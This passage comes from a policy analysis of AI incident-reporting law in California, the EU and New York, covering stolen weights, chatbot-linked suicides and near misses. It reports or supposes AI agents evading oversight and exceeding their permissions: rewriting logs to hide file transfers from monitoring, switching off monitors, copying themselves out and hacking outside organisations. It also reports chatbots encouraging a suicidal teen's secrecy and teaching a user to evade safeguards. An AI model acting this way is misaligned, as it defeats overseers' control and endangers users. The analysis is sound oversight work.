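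A warning would be most useful immediately after the theft. Injuries might come months later, and investigators might never trace them to the stolen model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts events that could have caused harm as incidents, which would include this theft. A Californian company that had signed the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report the theft to the EU, but would not have to report it to the state.

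SB 53's chapter on employee protections defines the weights category more broadly, so damage to property is enough to qualify. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not expand what companies must report.

In the second case, a company's own coding agent is doing routine work on internal software. When a monitoring program flags some of its file transfers, the agent rewrites the activity log to hide them. Nobody was testing it for deception. The agent has deceived its developer to get around monitoring, so the only remaining question is whether its conduct demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

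The company would struggle to deny the link to 50 deaths if the agent was secretly copying itself to outside servers, but the link would be far-fetched if the agent was hiding a failed update to the staff lunch menu. Most real cases would probably fall between these, and the company judges them first. The category would also not cover an agent that deceived only a customer, such as a bank using it to check accounts, because the agent has to deceive the developer.

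In the third case, a user kills himself after months of long conversations in which a chatbot encouraged his despair. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, nobody stole anything, and the chatbot did not deceive its developer. That leaves loss of control, which SB 53 does not define. The phrase more naturally describes a model that escapes or resists human direction than this chatbot, which was answering its user as it always did. The state's lawyers could still argue that a chatbot that breaks its developer's rules on suicidal users is out of control, and the act tells courts to interpret it liberally.

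The company would therefore probably not have to report the death in California. Even 60 similar deaths probably wouldn't change that, because a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident, which excludes most cumulative harm. The company might have to report the death in the EU, where a death that a system indirectly caused is a serious incident.

### Deadlines, penalties and the public's right to file

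The reporting duty applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later fine-tuning. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large frontier developers" and have further duties, such as sending the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. In September 2025 the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies above both thresholds: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

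A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, and the developer may amend it later. The deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so a developer that noticed a theft of weights in March and learned in June that someone had used them to injure a person would have 15 days from the June discovery to report.

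If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Assembly committee's analysis gives the example of a company that detects that its model helped develop a bioweapon. But the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. On a strict reading, an unused bioweapon would not count because it has not yet harmed anyone, so SB 53 would not require the company to tell the authorities. The rule works better when a model out of its developer's control has already hurt someone and may hurt others.

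A large frontier developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. An earlier version set the maximum at $10 million. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty is for breaches such as failing to report or making false statements, not for causing deaths, so the San Francisco Public Press misreads it when it divides the $1 million by 50 deaths to get $20,000 a life.

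Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty provision does not mention them. In the San Francisco Public Press, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, argues that companies have no reason to comply without a financial penalty, and that even a low one sends a message. By her reasoning, a start-up with an extremely powerful model but little revenue would have no reason to report.

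A large developer can also bind itself to do more. SB 53 requires it to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and it can be fined for breaking its own framework. If a company promised in its framework to report every theft of model weights, it would have to do so until it removed the promise. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that a company can drop a commitment just by publishing an updated policy.

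Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where both developers and members of the public can file confidential reports. A hacked firm or an injured bystander could therefore report harm without waiting for the AI company to do so. But a public report must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and an outsider will rarely know whether a model deceived its developer. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

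### Why the definition is so narrow

Much of the narrowing of SB 53 came late. The committee's analysis lists changes that supporters made to address opposition, including limiting some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. They also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When asked why particular lines had changed, Wiener's staff said they could not answer.

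Transformer's article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the industry's general objections were needless paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. The paperwork objection has some force against a law that makes companies report every odd output, but very little against one that makes them report stolen weights, because such thefts should be rare and the company would be investigating them anyway.

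The possibility that federal law would override, or preempt, state law gave legislators another reason for caution. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* noted soon after Newsom signed the law that Congress was still considering whether to preempt state AI laws. A law limited to mass casualties is easier to defend in Washington than one that governs everyday chatbot conversations. SB 53 still drew criticism despite its narrow scope. Broadband Breakfast reports that President Trump has since issued an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI.

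A broad definition could also bring in more reports than the agency can handle. Cal OES has to review every report that a developer files, so each new category adds work for an office that also handles wildfires and earthquakes. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But an agency can manage volume by sorting reports, with brief notices for minor events and full accounts for serious ones, whereas a narrow definition would keep some incidents from being reported to it at all.

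Critics reply that no publicly known event has met the definition. In August 2026 a Cal OES official told legislators that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local writes that SB 53 also did not cover the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the takeover of the German website. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

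The critics' evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Reports to Cal OES are confidential, so a company could have filed one without the public knowing, and in most years no incident should meet a threshold set for catastrophes. The stronger criticism is that the law does not require companies to report some incidents of the kind that prompted it. The Legislature's findings name AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers that led to the law, but when AI agents escaped their tests and hacked real organisations in 2026, the companies had no duty to tell the state.

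The law's update procedure is unlikely to fix this. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The statute does not require it to review the definition of "critical safety incident". The department could comment on that definition anyway, but only the Legislature can change it.

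### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections to keep models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

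This was a change of position for OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Legislature, the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's requirements if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 as passed gives no credit for signing the EU's Code.

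The proposal would usefully widen the law. The word "could" would bring in near misses, and harm to a third party's data would count even if nobody was injured. Requiring monitoring would also help, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. However, the proposal as published calls for monitoring without stating that developers must report what they find, or how quickly. If the amendment required only monitoring, Cal OES would be no better informed.

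The definition also closely fits the Hugging Face break-in but covers little else. It would still exclude stolen weights, because they belong to the developer and not to a third party. It would exclude the suicide too, and an agent that defaced a public website without reaching anything confidential.

OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August. Legislators could still amend bills that late, as they did with SB 813 on 24 and 26 August, before the Assembly passed it on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that the Legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the session's last day. Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major ones by 30 September, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws*.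 The two articles list subjects including children's safety, chatbots, data brokers and AI auditing, but not the reporting of safety incidents, so it seems very likely that OpenAI's amendment did not pass.

After the session, California legislators questioned AI executives and experts at an October hearing, which Leathley (2026) describes in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that California would need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November the state published recommendations for further AI safety legislation, covering safety standards, continuing oversight of developers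 and emergency powers. These are only recommendations, so companies will enter 2027 with the 2025 definition of an incident unless legislators act very quickly.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 was considerably broader than SB 53. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a safety incident was reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The bill covered the theft or escape of a model, the loss of human control, and a model acting autonomously without a user's request. A spokesman for its Senate sponsor said reportable incidents could include events that had not yet led to harm.

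Under that wording, a company would probably have had to report the stolen weights in the first invented case. It would still have been doubtful whether the company had to report the suicide, because the test concerned the risk of mass harm. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after lawmakers had agreed to bring it closer to California's law, so the bill's wording is a poor guide to what companies must report in 2027. Singer and colleagues describe the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53.

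New York kept a shorter deadline. Hochul's announcement gave companies 72 hours to report after determining that an incident had occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A faster report helps most when an incident is still spreading, such as when an agent is moving from one company's servers to another's. The shorter deadline doesn't help with events outside the law's definition of an incident.

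Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, is the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), a release from Wiener's office. California had dropped this requirement. Audits could make incident reports more reliable, since an auditor who reads a company's logs may find an event that the company missed or wrongly judged too minor to report. How much auditors find will depend on their access. When OpenAI let outside researchers study the Hugging Face break-in, it limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

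### What a federal law could replace

Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rules instead, even if they do not require any report to California. In that case, Cal OES might learn of an incident only if the federal agency passed it on.

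In September 2026, Mission Local reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Broadband Breakfast reports that Wiener has suggested SB 53 as a national standard. ARI opposes this, partly because Congress updates laws much more slowly than California does. It wants any federal law to let an agency change the list of reportable incidents, which Cal OES cannot do. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed an AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding the results it gets), which he blames for the OpenAI incident.

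The Trump administration has favoured self-regulation, and the heads of leading AI companies endorsed that approach in Washington at the end of September, according to Mondaq. An executive order cannot normally cancel a state statute by itself, but an act of Congress can. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the clause that says so, unlike the one on designated federal rules, sets no minimum standard for the federal law. Congress could therefore end the reports to California without requiring companies to report to anyone else.

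## Harm in private conversations

Private harm is harm known only to the user, or to the user and their family, although the company's logs may record it. The death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, is an unusually well-documented example. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August (*Raine v. OpenAI*).

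### What the software flagged

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines' lawyers at Edelson PC allege that Adam came to treat ChatGPT as his closest confidant, that it gave him information about methods of suicide, and that it urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

The lawyers say OpenAI's moderation software, which estimates how likely a message or image is to contain harmful content, examined everything in these conversations. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT had stored Adam's age in its memory, and he had sent it photographs of self-harm injuries. The last photograph he sent, a few hours before his death, showed his preparations, but the software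 scored it 0 per cent.

The lawyers present these figures as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time, but they attribute the final score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. If the lawyers got the scores by running that tool over Adam's saved chats, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not necessarily what it had on file.

Public probing had little chance of finding this fault. According to the lawyers, figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 show that GPT-4o got a perfect score in tests on self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions, but only 73.5 per cent in longer dialogues. A hobbyist who typed one blunt question about suicide would probably have got a proper answer and had nothing to post. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and that it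 had learned this "over time". It therefore knew of the general flaw before it told the public, though this does not show what it knew about Adam.

The case became public because his parents searched his devices after he died. Their lawyers write that OpenAI's role "would have remained hidden forever" otherwise. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times broke the story, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims*. That was 137 days after his death.

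A later death came to light in much the same way. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, and his parents had sued OpenAI by mid-October, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The parents say he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody alerted them.

The Raines' case appears to have produced no ruling on the merits by late 2026. In February the Superior Court in San Francisco ordered that twelve suits against OpenAI be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among them. Coordination groups related cases without deciding who is right. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product or whether free speech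 law protects what it writes.

A similar suit against another chatbot maker, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Families may wait years for a court to decide whether a chatbot caused a death, and if they settle, no court may ever decide.

### Whether a flag counts as knowledge

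Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines that run from when a company becomes aware of a serious incident, but the Commission's draft guidance doesn't define "aware". SB 53's deadlines run from "discovering" an incident. If an automated flag counted as awareness, OpenAI might have been aware of the danger to Adam for months. If an employee must have read the messages, OpenAI may have learned of his death only from the lawsuit or the press.

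A flag is an estimate about the content of a message. A student's essay on *Romeo and Juliet* could trigger one, and more than half of the flags in Adam's conversations had a confidence of 50 per cent or less. OpenAI could not have learned from the flags that he had died, because when a user dies the messages stop, as they do when someone switches to another chatbot.

The photographs are stronger evidence. If Adam's injuries were serious enough to need medical treatment, then his health had already been harmed, and OpenAI's systems had pictures of it. The lawyers say the software correctly recognised these injuries, and that OpenAI could have sent such messages to human reviewers but chose not to do so for conversations about suicide.

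If a company counted as aware of an incident only after a person had read the conversation, it could stay unaware by employing no reviewers. If every automated flag counted, the AI Office would receive a great many reports about people who had come to no harm, and companies would have a reason to make their software less sensitive. A more workable rule would treat a company as aware once the flags on one account would have led a careful company to have someone review it. Article 55(1)(c) gives this rule some support because it requires model providers to track serious incidents as well as report them. But the text does not go that far, and today a company could reasonably argue that a flag alone does not make it aware of a serious incident.

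### The Raine facts under the reporting laws

Neither law applied when Adam died. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the EU's duty on model providers began in August 2025. Suppose a 16-year-old in Lyon died this year after similar conversations with a chatbot running on a model with systemic risk.

The company might not learn of the death until the family contacted it, so the first of the four conditions might not be met for months. Once the company knew, the EU's definition would probably cover the death, because it includes deaths to which an AI system "indirectly" leads. The user's own decision is an intermediate step, much like the decision of a doctor misled by a faulty scan analysis. Under the Commission's draft test for causation, a company could not avoid reporting merely by showing that the teenager was already at risk.

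OpenAI's defence in the Raine case shows how a company might argue otherwise. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes a passage in which the company also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product.

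The hundred referrals matter, but other replies in the same conversations may still have contributed to the harm. Earlier risk factors can make a harmful reply more dangerous. The claim that the use was unforeseeable looks weakest, at least for deciding whether to report. The Raines' lawyers cite instructions from May 2024 in which OpenAI told ChatGPT how to treat users who discuss suicide, and a company writes such instructions because it expects those conversations.

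A lawsuit also requires more proof than an incident report. The Raines have to prove their case, whereas a provider must report a death under Article 73 once it suspects a causal link.

The company makes the first judgement about causation while a lawsuit is under way or likely. Its lawyers will hesitate to tell the AI Office that a link is probable while telling a jury that there is none. The Code of Practice's rule that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing should help in Europe, but a voluntary European code does not bind a court in San Francisco. The AI Office can now demand documents and check the company's judgement, but only if someone has told it about the death.

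If the company first learned of the death from a lawsuit, the Code would give it ten days to report the death to the AI Office, even though newspapers had already covered it. The report would not have helped the family find out what had happened, but it could still be useful because it would include an analysis of the cause and any similar cases the company had found.

The Raine case does not meet the second condition under SB 53, because a single suicide probably falls outside the law's definition of a reportable incident. The company could therefore know all the facts of the case and still not have to report it to California.

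### Tumbler Ridge

In another case, OpenAI's staff did know about an alarming account. On 10 February 2026, its user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. The warning signs were in private conversations, although the victims were third parties.

OpenAI had found the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, through automated tools and human investigators, and banned it. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. The leaders decided against it.

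OpenAI later said that it refers users to the police only when their activity indicates "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). It said it avoids applying the policy too widely because unannounced police visits can be distressing and raise privacy concerns. Roblox, a gaming platform, had also banned the shooter, who had posted about psychotic breaks and mass shooters elsewhere online, so each company saw only part of the shooter's online activity.

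The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* describes a letter in which OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had discovered the second account only after the police named the shooter.

An incident reporting law would have done little here before the attack, because such laws mainly require companies to tell regulators about harm that has already happened. In June 2025 nobody had been hurt, so the case would not have met the EU's definition of a serious incident, even if the EU's reporting duty had been in force. After the attack, a company under that duty would have had to decide whether its chatbot had indirectly led to the deaths. SB 53 was in force by then, but eight deaths are below its threshold for a catastrophic risk. A duty to warn, which requires someone to tell the police or a potential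 victim about a danger, might have prevented the attack.

OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the shooting, and the press reported the banned account within ten days. Some of the conversations came out only in September. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports that an American journalist revealed them after learning that ChatGPT had taught the shooter to get around its own safeguards. If that is right, the most useful information for preventing a repeat concerned a flaw in the product, and it took seven months to become public.

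OpenAI promised the Canadian government stronger procedures for contacting the police "when conversations cross the line into an imminent and credible risk", and a direct contact for Canadian police. This threshold is almost the same as the one its staff thought the account did not meet in 2025. Unless they now interpret it differently, a similar account could also go unreported to the police.

British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). On 18 November, OpenAI told the federal court hearing suits over the shooting that it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats of violence (Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026). The comparison is imperfect because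 a therapist knows the patient and has training in judging threats. But the employees who argued for a warning had read enough to be worried, and a court could ask what the company was obliged to do at that point.

### Laws written for chatbot companions

California has two laws aimed more directly at private harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT arguably fits the definition, since people use it for much more than that.

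Since 1 January 2026, an operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include crisis service referrals for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not include personal information about users, and the office must publish data from them.

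These reports would reveal very little about a case like Adam's. If OpenAI's account is accurate, his conversations would have added more than 100 referrals to the annual total, and a reader could take them as evidence that the protocol was working. The report would not mention his death. A higher total could mean that more users were in distress, that the software had become better at spotting them, or that the chatbot had more users.

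An earlier version of SB 243 would have required more informative figures. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, operators would have had to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The final law requires neither count. Operators must still measure suicidal thoughts by evidence-based methods, but they don't have to report the results, and the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

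The second law is SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027 and protect users under 18. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline, or both, so an operator can choose the helpline without telling a parent. An earlier version would have required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk, according to another analysis for the California Legislature.

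The duty becomes stricter after serious harm. An operator that knows of a child's death or serious self-harm "based on the child user's conversations" must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Adam sent photographs of injuries in March and again on 4 April. A similar law in 2025 could have required OpenAI to contact his parents at least a week before he died if a company knows of an injury when its software recognises it, but would have required nothing if only an employee's knowledge counts.

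The phrase "based on" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the company learned of the harm from the conversations, or that the conversations caused it. The second reading would let a company avoid the duty by denying causation. The first fits the law's purpose better, but it works badly for deaths because the conversations rarely show that a user has died.

SB 1119 does not require operators to report a death to the state, but it gives outsiders new ways to report one. From July 2027, operators must let third parties report child safety incidents to them, and the Attorney General must open a complaints channel by 2028. Independent audits start by 2029. These measures do little for adults. Three of the five deaths in the court motion that The Volokh Conspiracy describes were of adults, aged 23, 26 and 48.

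### Privacy, false alarms and silence

The strongest objections to wider duties concern the monitoring they might require. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A rule requiring human review of every flagged account would mean that people review more private conversations.

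Even very good software would often raise false alarms. Suppose a company screens a million users, of whom 100 are in immediate danger, and its software is right 99.8 per cent of the time about both groups. That is the highest accuracy the Raines' lawyers cite from OpenAI's documentation for detecting self-harm content, which is easier than predicting a suicide. The software would find nearly all of the 100, but it would also flag about 2,000 people who were not in immediate danger, so about 95 per cent of its alarms would be wrong.

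How much this matters depends on the response. Showing 2,000 people a helpline number they don't need does little harm, but sending the police to 2,000 homes could do a lot. Some people would also stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought it might call the police or their parents, and a few of them may have nobody else to talk to. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because chat logs don't record what people decide not to say.

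The objections are much weaker against a duty to report deaths to a regulator after the fact. Such a report needs the user's age, the model, the dates and an account of what went wrong, but not a name or a transcript, and it doesn't send anyone to the user's home. The law could also set the reporting deadline to run from when a family, the police or a lawyer tells the company about a death, which would require no extra scanning of conversations. That would help families who don't want to sue, and it would cover adults. It would still miss people who die without anyone looking through their chats, and for them the company's own flags may be the only sign that a chatbot was involved.

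## Dangerous capabilities and near misses

Some AI failures are dangerous to publish because the evidence would help other people do harm. The clearest case is a method that reliably gets a chatbot to give real help with a biological or chemical weapon. A hobbyist who finds one cannot safely post a screenshot, and even a rough description might be enough for a skilled reader to reproduce the method. A responsible hobbyist tells only the company, so outsiders cannot check the claim, compare results or press the company for a fix.

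The company often knows about such a failure because an outsider has told it or its own testers have found the same thing, unless the only person who knows intends to exploit it. The main weakness is legal coverage, the second of the four conditions, because a company can know all about a dangerous ability and still not be required to report it.

### Duties that begin with harm

With few exceptions, the EU AI Act and SB 53 require a report only after harm has happened. That timing is tolerable for faults that cause small harms repeatedly, because a report on the first case can prevent later ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes incident reporting as a way to limit further harm and expose weak controls, not to prevent hazards in advance. But the first use of a weapon may kill hundreds of people, so a report that an AI system has helped someone with weapons is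 most useful before anyone acts on that help.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, also point out that a developer can see its model helping someone with a weapon but cannot see what that person does afterwards. A duty to report that starts with harm therefore depends on an event the developer may never observe. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely unless someone acts, and no single party can see both the danger and its results.

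Their model is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. The comparison supports a short list of events that companies must always report. It is less helpful for recognising those events, because a laboratory can confirm smallpox, but experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a weapon. The test of likely harm also seems too strict. Most people who learn how to get past a chatbot's safeguards will never build a weapon, so a company could truthfully say that almost any single failure was unlikely to cause severe harm.

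### The exceptions

Gomez and colleagues consider SB 53's deception category the only reporting trigger in the two laws that clearly applies without confirmed harm, although some breaches of fundamental rights in the EU come close. The category does not cover weapons knowledge, because a model that explains a nerve agent to anyone who phrases the question cleverly has not deceived its developer. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final text of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition, so that law will have the same gap from January 2027.

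In Europe, the Code of Practice's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches also covers a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company could argue that such a case counts only if it causes harm, because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions and the Act defines a serious incident by its harm. That argument is weak, because it would leave the five-day category covering almost nothing. But this category, too, is about break-ins and thefts, so it does not cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

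After a near miss, the Code may require a company to reassess its safety framework or update its Model Report, the document in which it justifies releasing a model. If a serious incident happens later, the company's report on that incident must include any related pattern of near misses.

None of these duties requires a company to notify the AI Office within a fixed number of days. The company should update a Model Report in "a reasonable amount of time" and then has five business days to share the confirmed update. The Code also treats near misses in other companies' similar models as grounds for an update. This is sensible because a trick that works on one chatbot may work on others, but the Code does not require companies to tell one another about their near misses.

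### Reports that look ahead

SB 53 has one reporting duty that does not depend on an incident. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the company chooses another "reasonable schedule" and informs Cal OES in writing (statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law does not specify what a summary must contain.

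A summary can therefore be accurate and still omit important details of dangerous behaviour. Suppose a company's coding agent tries to switch off a monitoring program in four of 200 internal tasks. The summary could report a low rate of unwanted behaviour and an acceptable level of risk, and leave Cal OES unaware of what the agent did, what prompted it or whether it nearly succeeded.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban gives companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk. The post's author replied that companies must publish some information anyway. Both points are fair, and together they suggest that companies will file something but their lawyers will keep it short.

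Nobody has a clear duty to check the summaries. Cal OES must review companies' incident reports, but the law does not require it to review the summaries, and the reporting provisions give it no power to demand the full assessments. It must limit the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Officials may send incident reports and employees' disclosures to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. The annual report that Cal OES must produce from 2027 covers only incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page gives no count of the summaries or incident reports that the agency has received.

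ARI, which wants a stronger federal law, complains that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. That seems right for the internal-use summaries. The public learns a little more when a large developer releases a model, because the developer must then publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact this document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must normally explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

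The EU Code's Model Reports are much more detailed. A company that has signed the Code must give the AI Office its report by the time it releases the model, although the Office can accept an interim version for up to 15 business days. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would fail. It must also compare the model's risks with and without safeguards and describe the safeguards' limits. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months.

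The company must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a model gave a dangerous answer in 2 per cent of test runs, five random samples would miss all of those answers about 90 per cent of the time (0.98⁵). The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the company to include any test run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but the company decides which runs qualify.

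The AI Office can ask for more samples or test the model itself. The Code also requires companies to use independent evaluators, unless an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds none who are qualified. The company chooses the evaluators and must explain its choice. How much of this the AI Office can check will depend on its staff. The experts who led the drafting of this part of the Code wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, nearly three times as many as The Next Web counted in the unit that holds the new powers.

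Each system covers something the other misses. Model Reports are tied to a model's release, so a model that a company uses only internally may never have one, while California's summaries specifically cover internal use. But those summaries do not cover dangerous abilities in a released product, and the public transparency reports come out only with a new or substantially modified model. If a company discovers a serious failure the day after release, months could pass before any scheduled document covers it.

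### Whether companies should have to report near misses

Other industries offer the best argument for compulsory near-miss reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) credits systematic monitoring with making aviation, nuclear power and medicines safer. Gomez and colleagues note that international civil aviation rules require investigations of near misses and follow a no-blame principle. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so investigators can learn how things go wrong without waiting for people to die. This reasoning applies even more strongly to AI catastrophes, because investigators should not have to wait for the first attack to start learning.

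Few governments have built anything similar for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in only 6 of the 24 countries it assessed, while 16 had such arrangements for identifying and monitoring signs of risk. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential channels. Still, the gap suggests that governments are better at watching for AI risks than at getting companies to share what they have seen.

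A serious objection is that there could be too many reports. Suppose a company handles 500 million conversations a day, and its software flags one in 100,000 as a possible attempt to get help with a weapon. That makes 5,000 flags a day, many of them from students, novelists and people testing the chatbot for fun. Sidhu and colleagues observe that large numbers of alerts already burden the company staff who sort them. An agency would learn more from ten good reports than from receiving every flag.

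Near misses are also hard to define. When two aircraft pass too close, anyone can measure the distance between them. A chatbot might refuse a dangerous request, answer half of it, or answer it fully with information from any university textbook, and people could disagree about which of these is a near miss. The EU's rules for reporting technology failures at financial firms avoid such arguments by setting numerical thresholds, such as more than 10 per cent of users affected or a duration of over 24 hours. These thresholds don't work for near misses, which by definition affect few people or none.

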